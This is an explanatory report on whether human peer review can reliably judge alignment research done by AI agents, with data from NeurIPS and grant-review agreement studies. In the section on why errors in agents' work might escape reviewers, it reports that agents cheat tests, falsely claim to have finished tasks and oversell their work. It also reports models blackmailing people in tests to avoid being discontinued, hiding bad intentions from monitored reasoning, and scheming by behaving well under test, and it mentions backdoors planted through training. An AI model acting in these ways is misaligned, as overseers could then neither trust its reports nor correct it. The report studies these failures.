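# Can human review reliably assess automated alignment research at scale?

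## Automated alignment research and what reviewing it means

Alignment research studies how to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems behave as their developers and users intend, and how to tell whether they do. The term is broad, and people in the field disagree about what it covers, as the founders of a new journal acknowledged in *An alignment journal coming soon*. Some of the work concerns faults that anyone can observe in a chatbot, such as flattering the user or inventing facts. Other work concerns future systems. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, says in *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* that its own team aims to reduce the risk of future AI causing catastrophes such as mass loss of life or permanent loss of human control.

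Until recently people did nearly all of this work, but in 2026 AI agents do a good deal of it. An agent here is a language model with tools to search the literature and to write and run code, and it can work on a task for hours or days. Automated alignment research is alignment research in which such agents do much of the work of proposing, running or writing up studies. Someone still has to decide whether to believe the results, which in science usually means having experts review them.

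### What the research produces

The most familiar output is a training method, which is a procedure for changing how a model behaves, with measurements from before and after. For example, a method Anthropic published in July 2026 confines knowledge with dangerous uses to particular modules of a language model, so that the developer can switch those modules off. Another common output is an evaluation, which is a test for some property or fault. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a rule for scoring them. An interpretability result is a claim about what happens inside the network, for instance that a certain pattern of internal activity tracks whether the model treats a statement as true. Theoretical arguments, which include formal safety proofs and the theory of agents, may contain no data.

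*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses "overall safety assessment" to mean a judgement, based on a whole body of evidence, of how likely a system is to be safe. The danger in question is scheming, where an AI covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. The assessment might be a formal safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use), a risk report, or one person's considered opinion.

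A check that works on one of these objects can be useless on another. For example, a reviewer with enough computing power can check a training method by rerunning it, but can't check an argument about a much more capable system's goals that way.

### What agents do and what people keep

The most detailed figures come from AI companies and cover their research as a whole, so they are only a rough guide to alignment work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour by mid-August. OpenAI also sorted the agents' output into six phases of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Output had grown in every phase since January, but high-level planning was still a very small share of it. More than half of the agents' successful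 tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to deploy a system.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reaches a similar conclusion. Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but large gaps remain in choosing goals. The company says that people keep an edge "for now" in research taste, which includes judging which problems are worth working on, which findings to believe, and when to give up on an approach. That edge is shrinking. Anthropic's staff took 129 moments from real research sessions when the researcher had taken a detour, and asked various models what they would have done next. The best model in April 2026 proposed a better step than the human's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model in November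 2025. The staff picked those moments because the human had chosen badly, and another Claude judged the answers, so the result shows that models are improving but doesn't show that their judgement is better than people's in general.

In the 2026 projects where agents developed alignment methods, people chose the problem and how to score it. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, conclude that the bottleneck is moving from proposing and executing ideas to designing evaluations. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, makes a similar distinction, separating empirical research, conceptual research and the direct engineering of particular systems. He classes metric design as conceptual work, although in practice it is closely tied to experiments and "often the hardest part" of them. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*,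 similarly leaves people to decide which numbers are worth maximising, build threat models and interpret surprising results.

This division may not last. Bowkis and colleagues sketch a later stage in which agents invent the metrics and research programmes themselves and increasingly assemble the safety assessments too. People would then act roughly like a funding body, steering the research, allocating resources and evaluating the results, so the quality of their evaluation would matter a great deal.

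### How expert review works

Journals and machine learning conferences review papers in much the same way. An editor or programme chair first rejects submissions that are incomplete, out of scope or against the rules. The rest go to reviewers, typically two to four people who know the area. Each reads the paper separately and writes a report with its strengths, its weaknesses, questions for the authors and usually a score or recommendation. The authors then reply, either with a short rebuttal within a week or so at a conference, or usually with a revised manuscript at a journal, which may take months. Next, the reviewers discuss the paper among themselves or with the person in charge of it, and some change their scores. An editor makes the final decision at a journal, while at a conference this is usually done by an area chair, a senior researcher who oversees a batch of papers and whose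 recommendation the programme chairs confirm or overrule.

Research that a company uses only internally need not go through any of this. When it doesn't, whoever reads the agent's write-up is the reviewer, even without that title.

Reviewers normally see the paper and its appendices. Authors often supply code as well, but few reviewers run it. Reviewers almost never see the experiment logs or the runs that the authors abandoned, and those can matter more than anything in the paper. Suppose a method has no effect, and each run has a 5% chance of looking like a success by luck. A researcher who tries it twenty times with different random settings has a 64% chance of at least one apparent success (1 − 0.95²⁰). If the paper reports only that run, a reader cannot tell it from a real finding.

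Agents make this kind of selection very easy. Chen, Wen and Kirchner warn in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that the score they report for their agents is the best of roughly 150 scored methods and so is biased upwards. But agents also keep better records than people do. Wen and colleagues point out that human researchers typically publish their successes and leave out the promising ideas that failed, whereas an agent's logs contain every negative result by default. Reviewers of an automated project could therefore see far more of the work than reviewers of a human project usually do, if they have time to read the logs.

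### Agreement, accuracy and capacity

The question of whether human review can reliably assess this work combines three questions, about reviewer agreement, accuracy and capacity, that need different evidence. Reviewer agreement is how closely the scores or decisions of independent reviewers match on the same work. Accuracy is how well a review separates sound work from flawed work. Capacity is how much work the available reviewers can assess carefully in a given time.

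Agreement is the easiest to measure, since it takes only two reviews of the same paper and no knowledge of whether the paper is right. For the same reason, reviewers can agree on a paper that is wrong. For example, an agent might submit a paper reporting that a training method cuts a model's rate of deceptive answers from 30% to 5%. Because of a bug in the agent's code, many of the test questions were also in the training data, and the model has memorised the honest answers to them. The paper describes the data as the agent intended it to be, with no overlap. Two reviewers independently find the writing clear and the statistics sensible, and each gives the paper 8 out of 10. Their scores agree perfectly, but both reviewers have missed the flaw, and a third with the same document would probably miss it too.

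The same thing can happen across a batch of ten papers, four of them flawed. Suppose reviewers A and B accept the same eight and reject the other two, one flawed and one sound. Their agreement is 100%, yet they have caught only one of the four flawed papers and made the right decision on six of the ten. Reviewers C and D have different specialities. C rejects two of the flawed papers, D rejects the other two, and neither rejects a sound one. They agree on only six papers, but each is right about eight, and an editor who rejects any paper that either of them rejected gets all ten right.

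Disagreement between reviewers still sets a minimum on their error rate. When two reviewers give opposite verdicts on a paper that is either sound or flawed, one of them must be wrong. So if a pair disagrees on 40% of papers, their average error rate is at least 20%, which is exactly the rate for C and D. Agreement doesn't set a similar maximum, since A and B never disagree and each is wrong 40% of the time.

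Reviewers' available time sets the first limit on capacity. If a careful review takes ten hours, five reviewers who can each spare four hours a week can assess two papers a week. If agents produce twenty papers a week, the reviewers can give each paper one hour, read two properly and leave eighteen, or find a way to review more in the same time. The first option covers every paper but makes the reviews less accurate, so the number of papers a system processes is a poor measure of its capacity in the sense used here. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. Human review is arguably already the bottleneck for alignment methods, since the agents that Chen and colleagues ran proposed 1,601 methods, far more than a person could inspect by rerunning them.

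### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

How well someone can review research also depends on what they have to judge. Bowkis and colleagues, building on writing by the alignment researcher Jan Leike, place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy.

A crisp task is one whose success a clear test can settle, in a way that experts accept. The problem that Wen and colleagues gave their agents is an example from alignment. The agents had to train a strong model using only the labels that a weaker model supplied, and the measure of success was the "performance gap recovered":

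(trained model's score − weak model's score) ÷ (strong model's score when trained on correct answers − weak model's score)

A score of 0 means no improvement on the weak teacher, and a score of 1 means the poor labels did not reduce performance. People can dispute whether this setup is a good stand-in for humans supervising AI systems smarter than themselves, but there is little room to dispute whether an agent scored 0.5 or 0.9.

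A fuzzy task has no clear criteria for success, and competent experts may disagree about it. One example is deciding whether a model's reply to an anxious user is kind or sycophantic. Some cases will be borderline, but people can judge most replies well enough, and asking several people helps.

A hard-to-supervise task is a fuzzy task on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of judging how relevant an experiment on a "model organism", a model deliberately given a fault so that researchers can study it, is to whether the next generation of agents will scheme. Adding reviewers can average out independent, random errors, but if the reviewers share a mistaken assumption, adding more only increases confidence in the mistake, while agreement between them stays high. The evidence that Bowkis and colleagues offer for such shared errors comes largely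 from the history of science, such as physicists' long attachment to the luminiferous aether, the medium that light waves were supposed to travel through. This evidence is suggestive, but it does not measure how alignment researchers judge alignment work.

It is debatable how much of the field is like this. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith thinks that a lot of alignment research looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. He worries about the conceptual part, where reviewers have to rely on "just thinking about it", as they do in philosophy and futurism, and where the record of consensus and clear progress is much weaker.

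A single project often mixes results that are easy to check with decisions that require judgment. In automated red teaming, an agent searches for situations that make a model misbehave and counts the failures. That count depends on the agent's decisions about which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to read ambiguous transcripts. Benchmark scores depend on similar decisions, so a reviewer can confirm that a score went up and still not know how the model will behave in use. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging", even though benchmarks now quantify common failures such as deception.

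### What a wrong acceptance costs

Every review system lets some flawed work through. For most papers this is tolerable, because other researchers try to build on the result, fail, waste some months and eventually work out why. How much doubt a reviewer should tolerate depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If *p* is the probability that a paper is flawed, *a* the harm from accepting a flawed paper and *r* the harm from rejecting a sound one, accepting is the better choice only when *p* is below *r* ÷ (*a* + *r*). If the two harms are equal, the reviewer should accept any paper that is more likely sound than not. If a wrong acceptance is 99 times as harmful as a wrong rejection, the reviewer should accept only when the chance of a flaw is under 1%.

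*a* can be very high for safety results, because developers may not be able to find an error afterwards in the usual way. They can measure a more capable model's performance directly, adjust the training and try again, but they cannot put a possibly dangerous system in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does. *Giving AIs safe motivations*, another essay by Carlsmith, calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Bowkis and colleagues argue that an over-optimistic assessment could lead a developer to deploy a misaligned system before anyone notices the mistake. If that system helps to assess its successor, the mistake also affects the next judgement.

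Few alignment papers matter that much on their own. A wrong result about flattery in a small model does about as much harm as any other wrong result until someone cites it as a reason to trust a system. Wrongly rejecting a result can also do harm, because a developer may go ahead without a safety method that would have worked.

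## Arguments over whether people can check research done by machines

Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI in 2022 and now works on it at Anthropic, has argued for years that AI systems should do much of the alignment research while people judge the results. His argument depends on the claim that evaluating work is easier than generating it. If this is true of alignment research, people can supervise work they could not have done themselves.

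### The case that judging is easier than producing

Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, gives examples from many fields of things that are easier to judge than to produce. The mathematical example is NP, a class of problems for which a computer can quickly check any proposed solution. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems have no quick method for finding a solution. For instance, confirming that a school timetable has no clashes takes minutes, but making one can take weeks. In Leike's everyday examples, football crowds can tell who is winning without being able to play, and people can choose between phones they could not build.

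Leike compares the time needed to write and review research. A paper for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, typically takes over a thousand hours to write, while four three-hour reviews take twelve. Yet two committees that reviewed the same papers agreed on 77% of the decisions to accept or reject, which Leike considers very high for so little work. However, this figure measures only agreement, some of which would arise by chance because the conference rejects most papers.

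Leike also argues that anyone who hopes human researchers will solve alignment already assumes that people can recognise good alignment research. If this research were no easier to judge than to produce, a person who solved the problem could not convince anyone else, and every AI developer would have to find a solution for itself.

Leike acknowledges exceptions to the claim that evaluation is easier than generation. Writing your signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is your signature, and cryptography works because some messages are easy to scramble and very hard to unscramble. The exceptions closest to alignment involve an author who wants to mislead. For example, someone can plant a backdoor in a model (a hidden way to make it misbehave) by controlling only the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who has never heard of this trick would read the training code and find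 nothing wrong. Leike is also unsure how much easier evaluation is when reviewers consider the code too risky to run, since rewriting it from scratch could then be less work than finding a hidden flaw.

In one of the commercial examples, shoppers can judge a phone by using it, but they can't tell what is in a nutritional supplement without laboratory equipment, and many supplements don't contain what is on the label. An alignment method claimed to produce good behaviour in situations nobody can safely test is more like the supplement than the phone.

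Leike proposes that people shouldn't use anything an AI produced if they can't rigorously evaluate it. This rule wastes some good research, but it is sensible when reviewers know that a result is beyond them, a situation Carlsmith calls "cluelessness". It doesn't help when a reviewer finds a flawed result convincing and approves it. Carlsmith calls this "sycophancy", where the AI's output appeals to the judge's biases.

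### A proof that nobody has to read

Mathematics has the clearest example of people relying on work they could not have done. A human or an AI can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a computer can then check every step. Nobody has to read the proof, which would take a person well over a year of full-time work for a million lines at ten seconds a line.

People must still confirm that the formal statement at the end is the theorem in question, that the proof doesn't rely on extra assumptions, and that the checking program works. But the formal statement is usually far shorter than the proof, even counting the definitions it uses, and mathematicians can generally agree on what it should be. These checks work even if the author was dishonest or nobody understands the argument.

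Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) gives a theorem prover as an example of an AI that would be fairly safe and clearly useful, because a proof checker can reject every wrong proof. Such a prover would speed up the parts of alignment that rest on formal mathematics and could help find security holes in software.

Alignment research outside formal proofs has weaker checks. Anyone with the data and enough computing power can recompute a score such as the performance gap recovered. Researchers can also test an auditing method by giving a model a hidden objective and seeing whether the method finds it. But an agent can raise a test score by training on the test questions, whereas Lean accepts only valid proofs, even when the author tries to cheat. Nobody has written a formal statement of "this model will behave safely when people use it" that a program could check,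 so people have to judge whether a score supports that claim.

### Judging the output and judging the process

Carlsmith distinguishes output-focused evaluation from process-focused evaluation. To judge whether a string theory textbook is accurate, someone can read it and try to follow the claims, which is output-focused. Or they can ask who wrote it, what their reputation is and whether other physicists reviewed it, which is process-focused.

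Most judgements depend on both the output and assumptions about who produced it. Carlsmith gives the example of a detective who believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent. The detective is also assuming that Bob couldn't invent such a good story. If Bob were far cleverer, the same details would count for much less. Judgements that depend only on the output are rare. One example is checking the factors of a large number, where the judge can multiply them together without knowing who supplied them. Checking a proof in Lean is close to this.

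Output-focused evaluation requires judges who understand the work, or a way to extend what they can understand, such as splitting the task into parts or having AIs debate it. Carlsmith calls it an open question how far these methods can extend judges' understanding. A huge team of average online workers would probably struggle to assess new research in string theory, even with AIs arguing both sides.

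Process-focused evaluation has to infer how an AI behaves on tasks nobody can check from its behavior on tasks people can check. For instance, researchers might train a model on easy physics problems and test it on harder ones that they can still mark. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it on even harder problems. They could also use interpretability tools to look for signs of what the model is trying to do. A scheming model could undermine either kind of evidence, for example by behaving well whenever it suspects a test, so this approach works only if developers can detect or rule out scheming.

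The distinction also weakens Leike's argument that people must already be able to recognise good alignment work. When people review a colleague's paper, they usually have good reason to believe that the colleague was trying to get it right. They have less reason to believe this of an AI, so the same careful reading may leave more doubt. Even between people, careful reading is often not enough. Carlsmith quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about alignment, on his dispute with Paul Christiano, who proposed some of the methods for using AI to help human judges. Yudkowsky says that both of them were honest, but after ten years of argument onlookers still couldn't work out which of them was right.

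Leike is less keen on process evidence. The 2022 essay describes relying on how a model generalises, instead of evaluating what it does, as "flying blind", because nobody would notice when the generalisation stopped working. Carlsmith would presumably answer that a judge needs both, and needs more of one as the other gets weaker. In an automated project, the agent's logs supply some process evidence with little extra work.

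### Why errors in agents' work might escape reviewers

Bowkis and colleagues ask what would go wrong with agents that are not scheming to sabotage the research. They argue that if people judge some research tasks in a systematically flawed way, agents trained on those judgements will make mistakes on the same tasks, and later reviewers will tend to miss these mistakes because their judgement has the same flaw.

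There is good evidence that agents misreport their work. On coding tasks that are impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt reports from personal experience that AIs oversell their work and fail to mention problems, mostly on larger and harder tasks. But people caught all of these cases, and the coding ones were easy to catch because the testers knew in advance that no honest solution existed. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are relatively easy to catch, but they predict, for several separate reasons, that reviewers will find AI errors harder to catch than human ones.

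**Optimisation for approval.** Developers train agents on human feedback, which rewards work that looks right to the judges. Training reduces the kinds of error that judges spot but does not penalise those they miss. Bowkis and colleagues infer that the remaining errors will be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

As a hypothetical example, suppose an agent's papers contain 100 errors, 80 obvious and 20 subtle, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. They find 74 and miss 26. If training prevents the errors they found and changes nothing else, the next batch has 8 obvious errors and 18 subtle ones. Reviewers catch only 9 of these 26, so their detection rate falls from 74% to 35%. But they miss 17 errors instead of 26, so the research they approve has improved. If training also makes half of the 72 obvious errors that reviewers caught come back in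 a subtle form, reviewers miss about 49 errors, and the research they approve is worse than before training.

The argument depends largely on whether agents learn to avoid errors or to hide them. Bowkis and colleagues cite no measurement of this for research papers. Carlsmith mentions evidence of hiding in a related case. In a 2025 experiment, Baker and colleagues penalised a model for stating bad intentions in its written reasoning, and it stopped stating them but kept cheating. The argument would be weaker if reviewers caught the same share of errors in agents' papers as in comparable human papers, and if that share held steady as agents received more training on human approval.

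Experienced reviewers look for mistakes where people tend to make them, but agents work differently and may go wrong in places where nobody looks. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and saves it in a file called "scheming_test.py". The model under test can read the name, realise it is being tested and behave well. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake. A test's style alone might also reveal its origin, which would be harder for a reviewer to notice. Bowkis and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues to support the claim that models can recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues.

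The file name is a hypothetical example, and the 2024 study concerns what models can recognise, not what reviewers overlook. Strange errors can also be easy to spot, such as a reference to a paper that doesn't exist. Once one reviewer has thought of the file-name problem, a short script can check every project for it. This argument would be very weak if reviewers with some experience of agents' work caught these errors about as often as they caught errors made by humans.

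**Arguments that people cannot follow.** A method for aligning a system much more capable than people might rest on concepts that people don't have, or on patterns that a model has learned from huge amounts of data and can't put into words. Reviewers who couldn't follow the argument for such a method couldn't find an error in it. This is a conjecture about future systems, with no example cited. Machine-checked proofs are a partial counterexample, since people can rely on a proof they can't read if a machine can check it and the conclusion is short and clear. But arguments about how a model will behave don't usually come in that form.

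Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, replies that the next goal is only an automated researcher as good as the best human ones, and that experts can read and understand work at their own level. He agrees that they will no longer be able to do this with the work of more capable models, but wrote in January that models were not really superhuman yet. If experts could read an agent's explanation of its method and use it to predict the results of new experiments, even as the agents became more capable, that would be evidence against the conjecture.

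Agents produce research faster than people, so even at the same error rate they produce more errors in total. Reviewers under pressure to get through it all may also read less carefully. Bowkis and colleagues support this second point with a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues of automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated advice. The support is indirect, because following a computer's advice is a different task from reviewing a paper. Unreviewed papers also do no harm if the developer leaves them in the queue. The argument would fail if reviewers with a heavier workload found just as large a share of the errors.

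All of these problems would get worse if agents began to invent the metrics as well as optimise them. One flaw in a metric would then affect every study that used it.

### Whether later research would correct the mistakes

Science has progressed even though reviewers have always missed errors. Physicists, for example, eventually gave up the aether after Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues accept that this kind of iteration usually works in physics. They think it works less well in fields where hypotheses are hard to test, such as psychology, and that it may not have time to work in alignment, since AI systems could be deployed before errors are corrected.

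*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a researcher's note for the AI Security Institute's alignment team, describes the underlying problem as tasks that are "unsafe to verify", such as finding out whether a model would seize power given a real opportunity.

This applies to only part of the field, because most alignment experiments are safe to repeat. *Alignment is not solved* gives an example from Anthropic, whose earlier models would blackmail people in tests to avoid being discontinued. The company added training data aimed at this sort of behaviour, and the rate was essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. It could check whether the fix worked on the tests without risking a catastrophe.

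Carlsmith also argues that an event can be predictable even if it can't be tested. For example, he can be confident before he hands Bob a butcher's knife that Bob won't stab him with it, because of what he knows about Bob. This is reasonable, but Bob is the same person before and after he gets the knife, while a new model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked. Carlsmith agrees that new abilities can bring new problems, but he answers that researchers can study the new model too, provided that it isn't in a position to take over as soon as it exists.

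Nobody can safely repeat the decision to trust a model with real power, or the judgement that earlier results still apply to that model. These are a small part of alignment research, but the rest makes people safer only if that judgement is right.

Correction can also be too slow. Eighteen years passed between Michelson and Morley's experiment and Einstein's theory, while AI companies now release new models every few months. A reader commenting on Leike's 2026 essay pointed out that correction also depends on research groups making different mistakes. If one model, or a few closely related ones, did most of the research, the same mistake might appear throughout it and nobody would be able to notice. The commenter gave no figures for how often models' errors coincide. Competing companies' models may differ enough to catch some of each other's mistakes, and it should be possible to test this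 by experiment.

### Replies to the pessimists

One reply is that human researchers also learn what reviewers like, and their papers contain errors too. Bowkis and colleagues agree, and claim only that errors in agents' work will be harder to find. But they cite no experiment comparing how many errors reviewers miss in each kind of work. A developer that refuses to use automated research still has to decide whether its next model is safe, and may have to rely on human research that is slower and no more accurate.

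Leike mainly replies that researchers can make much of the work measurable. He concedes in *Alignment is not solved* that automated alignment research is a hard fuzzy task, and that Anthropic spent a good part of 2025 on research into such tasks and made little progress. He doesn't think this has to hold up automation. Weak-to-strong training already has a score. To measure how well-behaved a finished model is, Anthropic uses automated auditing, in which one AI tries to provoke bad behaviour from the model and another judges the transcript. Where no score exists, researchers could write a rubric, let agents optimise against it, and refine it until it is hard to cheat. They could also have agents repeat the most interesting results many times.

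These are reasonable ideas, and some already work. But repeating an experiment protects against luck but not against a bug that every repetition shares. Automated auditing depends on an AI judge, and Leike himself calls it "very imperfect". The commenter on the essay objects that fuzzy judgement isn't confined to particular tasks. An agent writing a new codebase decides what to plot, which patterns to mention and how to lay out the code readably. A task that looks crisp may involve dozens of such decisions, and a reviewer can't identify and check them all.

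The remaining reply is that AI can help the judge. *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023) gives the example of a large program full of subtle bugs. A person would struggle to find them, but could easily check a bug if an assistant pointed to the line and gave an input that makes it fail. That assistant could then help people train a better assistant for harder work, and so on. An early experiment on text summaries gave this idea some support, since people with AI-written critiques found 50% more flaws than they did alone.

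But an assistant helps more with finding flaws than with showing that there are none. If the assistant reports no flaws, the work may be sound, or the assistant may have missed the same thing as the reviewer. Leike said in the talk that it is hard to know when to trust an assistant on tasks that people can't evaluate directly. Bowkis and colleagues add that when people split a difficult judgement into parts, some parts still need judgement, and experts may disagree about them. Splitting helps as long as the parts are easier to judge than the whole, and nobody knows how often that is true in alignment.

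Carlsmith is hopeful partly because companies that want AI to design drugs or plan business strategy also need to know whether the results are any good, so a lot of money will go into solving the problem. But those companies can usually tolerate some mistakes, and their solutions may arrive too late to help with alignment.

### Predictions

The two sides expect different things from reviewers, and several of these are measurable.

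- If judging research is much easier than producing it, reviewers who spend a few hours on a paper should find most of the serious errors that someone has planted in it.
- If fuzzy tasks are the main difficulty, reviewers should agree more often about whether the code and statistics are correct than about whether a paper is important.
- If agents learn to please their judges, experts should think better of AI-written research on a first reading than after they have rerun the experiments or read the logs. The drop should be larger than for human papers.
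- Audits of automated projects should turn up kinds of error that are rare in human work, if agents really do make unfamiliar mistakes.
- If volume makes review worse, reviewers should find a smaller share of the errors as their workload grows.
- If AI help can make up for the limits of human judgement, reviewers with an assistant should find more real errors without many more false alarms, including errors of the kinds that experts usually miss.

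## Experiments that review the same paper twice

The 77% agreement that Leike cites comes from NeurIPS, which has twice sent a batch of its submissions to two separate committees to see how often they agreed. These experiments are the most direct measurements of reviewer agreement in machine learning. Neither could measure accuracy, because nobody knew which papers deserved to be accepted.

### NeurIPS 2014

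Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as programme chairs in 2014 and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions, split the reviewers at random into two committees, and sent each chosen paper to both. Each committee had an area chair and at least three reviewers per paper, and each paper's authors wrote a separate rebuttal for each committee. In the end, 166 papers completed the process.

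| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees gave opposite verdicts on 43 papers, or 26%, close to the organisers' guesses of 25% (Cortes) and 20% (Lawrence). People were surprised, though, that each committee accepted only about half of the papers the other accepted. A second run of the conference would therefore have changed about half of the programme.

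The overall agreement of 74% sounds much better than this, but some of it is due to chance, which Cohen's kappa corrects for:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 if the two committees always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. Committee 1 accepted 43 of the 166 papers (25.9%) and committee 2 accepted 44 (26.5%). If they had picked papers at random at those rates, they would both have accepted about 7% of the papers and both rejected about 54%, for a total agreement of 61.3%. They agreed on 123 papers, or 74.1%, so κ = (0.741 − 0.613) ÷ (1 − 0.613) ≈ 0.33, about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

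Cortes and Lawrence also analysed the individual scores. They treated each score as the sum of three parts: one shared by all the paper's reviewers, one for how harsh or generous the reviewer is in general, and one for the reviewer's particular opinion of that paper. The first and third parts were almost exactly equal in size. They don't find this very surprising, since reviewers judge novelty as well as rigour.

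Seven years later they compared the scores with citations. They found no correlation among accepted papers, but among the rejected papers they could trace, the ones with higher scores got more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. This is weak evidence about accuracy, because people cite papers for many reasons besides the papers being right, and accepted papers cover a narrow range of scores, which makes any correlation harder to see.

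### NeurIPS 2021

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, repeated the experiment with 882 papers when the conference was more than five times as large. They didn't tell the committees about it. Both committees accepted 99 papers, they disagreed on 203, and neither accepted the remaining 580.

The 203 split decisions are 23.0% of the total. The organisers calculated that two committees accepting papers at random, at the actual average rate of 22.7%, would disagree on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1% of papers. The real committees therefore disagreed about 35% less often than random ones, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.34. Of the papers one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%, while a random committee would have rejected 77%.

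Committees that never read the papers would agree on about 65% of them, which is the baseline for the 77% agreement that Leike considers very high. The 77% also counts as agreements 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6% of papers, and kappa is about 0.31.

The organisers found that a more selective conference would choose papers more arbitrarily. If NeurIPS had accepted only the papers that committees recommended for a talk or a "spotlight", one committee would have chosen 29 papers and the other 25, with three in common. This suggests that ordinary review scores may be a poor way to pick out the few alignment results that most deserve trust.

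Area chairs and their seniors also saw the other committee's reviews of the papers on which the two committees had split, and commented on 99 of them. In 48% of the responses, they considered the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In another 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. Counting near misses as agreement, based on how sure the area chairs had said they were, lowers the disagreement rate from 23% to 16%. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions.

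Some of the splits arose because the committees disagreed about how valuable a contribution was. In others, one committee had found a significant problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof, a flaw in the method or very similar earlier work. These cases are the most informative about accuracy, but the organisers don't give a count. They do report that they rejected four of the 203 papers because of a fatal flaw, although one committee had recommended accepting them. The experiment could not detect flaws that both committees missed.

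Reviewers agreed even less about ethics. One set of committees flagged 23 papers for ethical review and the other flagged 22, with only three in common. The organisers attributed this to uncertainty about which papers to flag. These flags may be a better guide than the acceptance decisions to how reviewers would handle a vague question about safety, although the numbers are small.

The experiment may have exaggerated the disagreement somewhat. The organisers asked authors to answer both committees independently, but some put more effort into the copy they thought had a better chance. For 50 papers, the authors commented only on the copy with the higher scores.

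### Journals and grants

Machine learning conferences are not unusually inconsistent. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average reliability was 0.34, so about a third of the variation in scores reflected agreement between reviewers of the same manuscript. The average kappa was 0.17, about half the NeurIPS figure, but NeurIPS compared whole committees, while journal studies generally compare single reviewers.

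Even 0.34 may be too high, because larger studies found less agreement. The likely reason is that small studies that find low agreement are less likely to be published. Bornmann and colleagues found no difference in agreement between disciplines, including between the natural and social sciences, but only seven of the 44 results in that comparison came from the natural sciences.

Grant reviewers do no better. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) copied the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. They found that the reviewers did not agree on the applications' quality, and concluded that the outcome depended more on who reviewed an application than on the research in it. The team told Hamilton (2018, *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from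 the great*) that each reviewer was consistent, but different reviewers gave very different scores for the same number of weaknesses.

*How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01 grant proposals?* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019) used a larger sample of 412 scientists and 48 proposals, with about 26 reviewers per proposal. It estimates that the average overall score from three reviewers has a reliability of 0.2. Reaching 0.5 takes twelve reviewers for the overall score and 17 to 21 for the proposal's significance, which the paper calls arguably the most subjective criterion. This somewhat supports the prediction that reviewers agree less on fuzzier questions.

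The NIH figures probably understate how reliable review would be for ordinary submissions. NIH eventually funded all 48 of these proposals, half of them after revision, so none can have been very bad. If submissions hardly differ in quality, reviewers have few real differences to agree on, and reliability will be low however carefully they read.

Other funders report figures from about 0.2 to 0.55, with exceptions. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework Programme for Research* reports very high agreement among experts' independent assessments, and between those assessments and the score after the experts met. It isn't clear how another funder could get the same result. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, looked for explanations, including reviewers' expertise and experience, in 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian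 funders. Most of the effects they found were small.

Reviewers seem to agree more often about weak work than about strong work. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top ones. Part of this gap would appear even if reviewers scored at random, because when few applications pass a threshold, two reviewers will agree by chance more often about failures than about successes.

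### Is agreement getting worse?

Nobody has run a two-committee experiment at NeurIPS since 2021. But ICLR, another large machine learning conference, publishes its reviewers' scores, and two papers from late 2026 use them to estimate how noisy the reviews are. If scores for the same submission differ almost as much as scores for different submissions, a score depends little on the submission.

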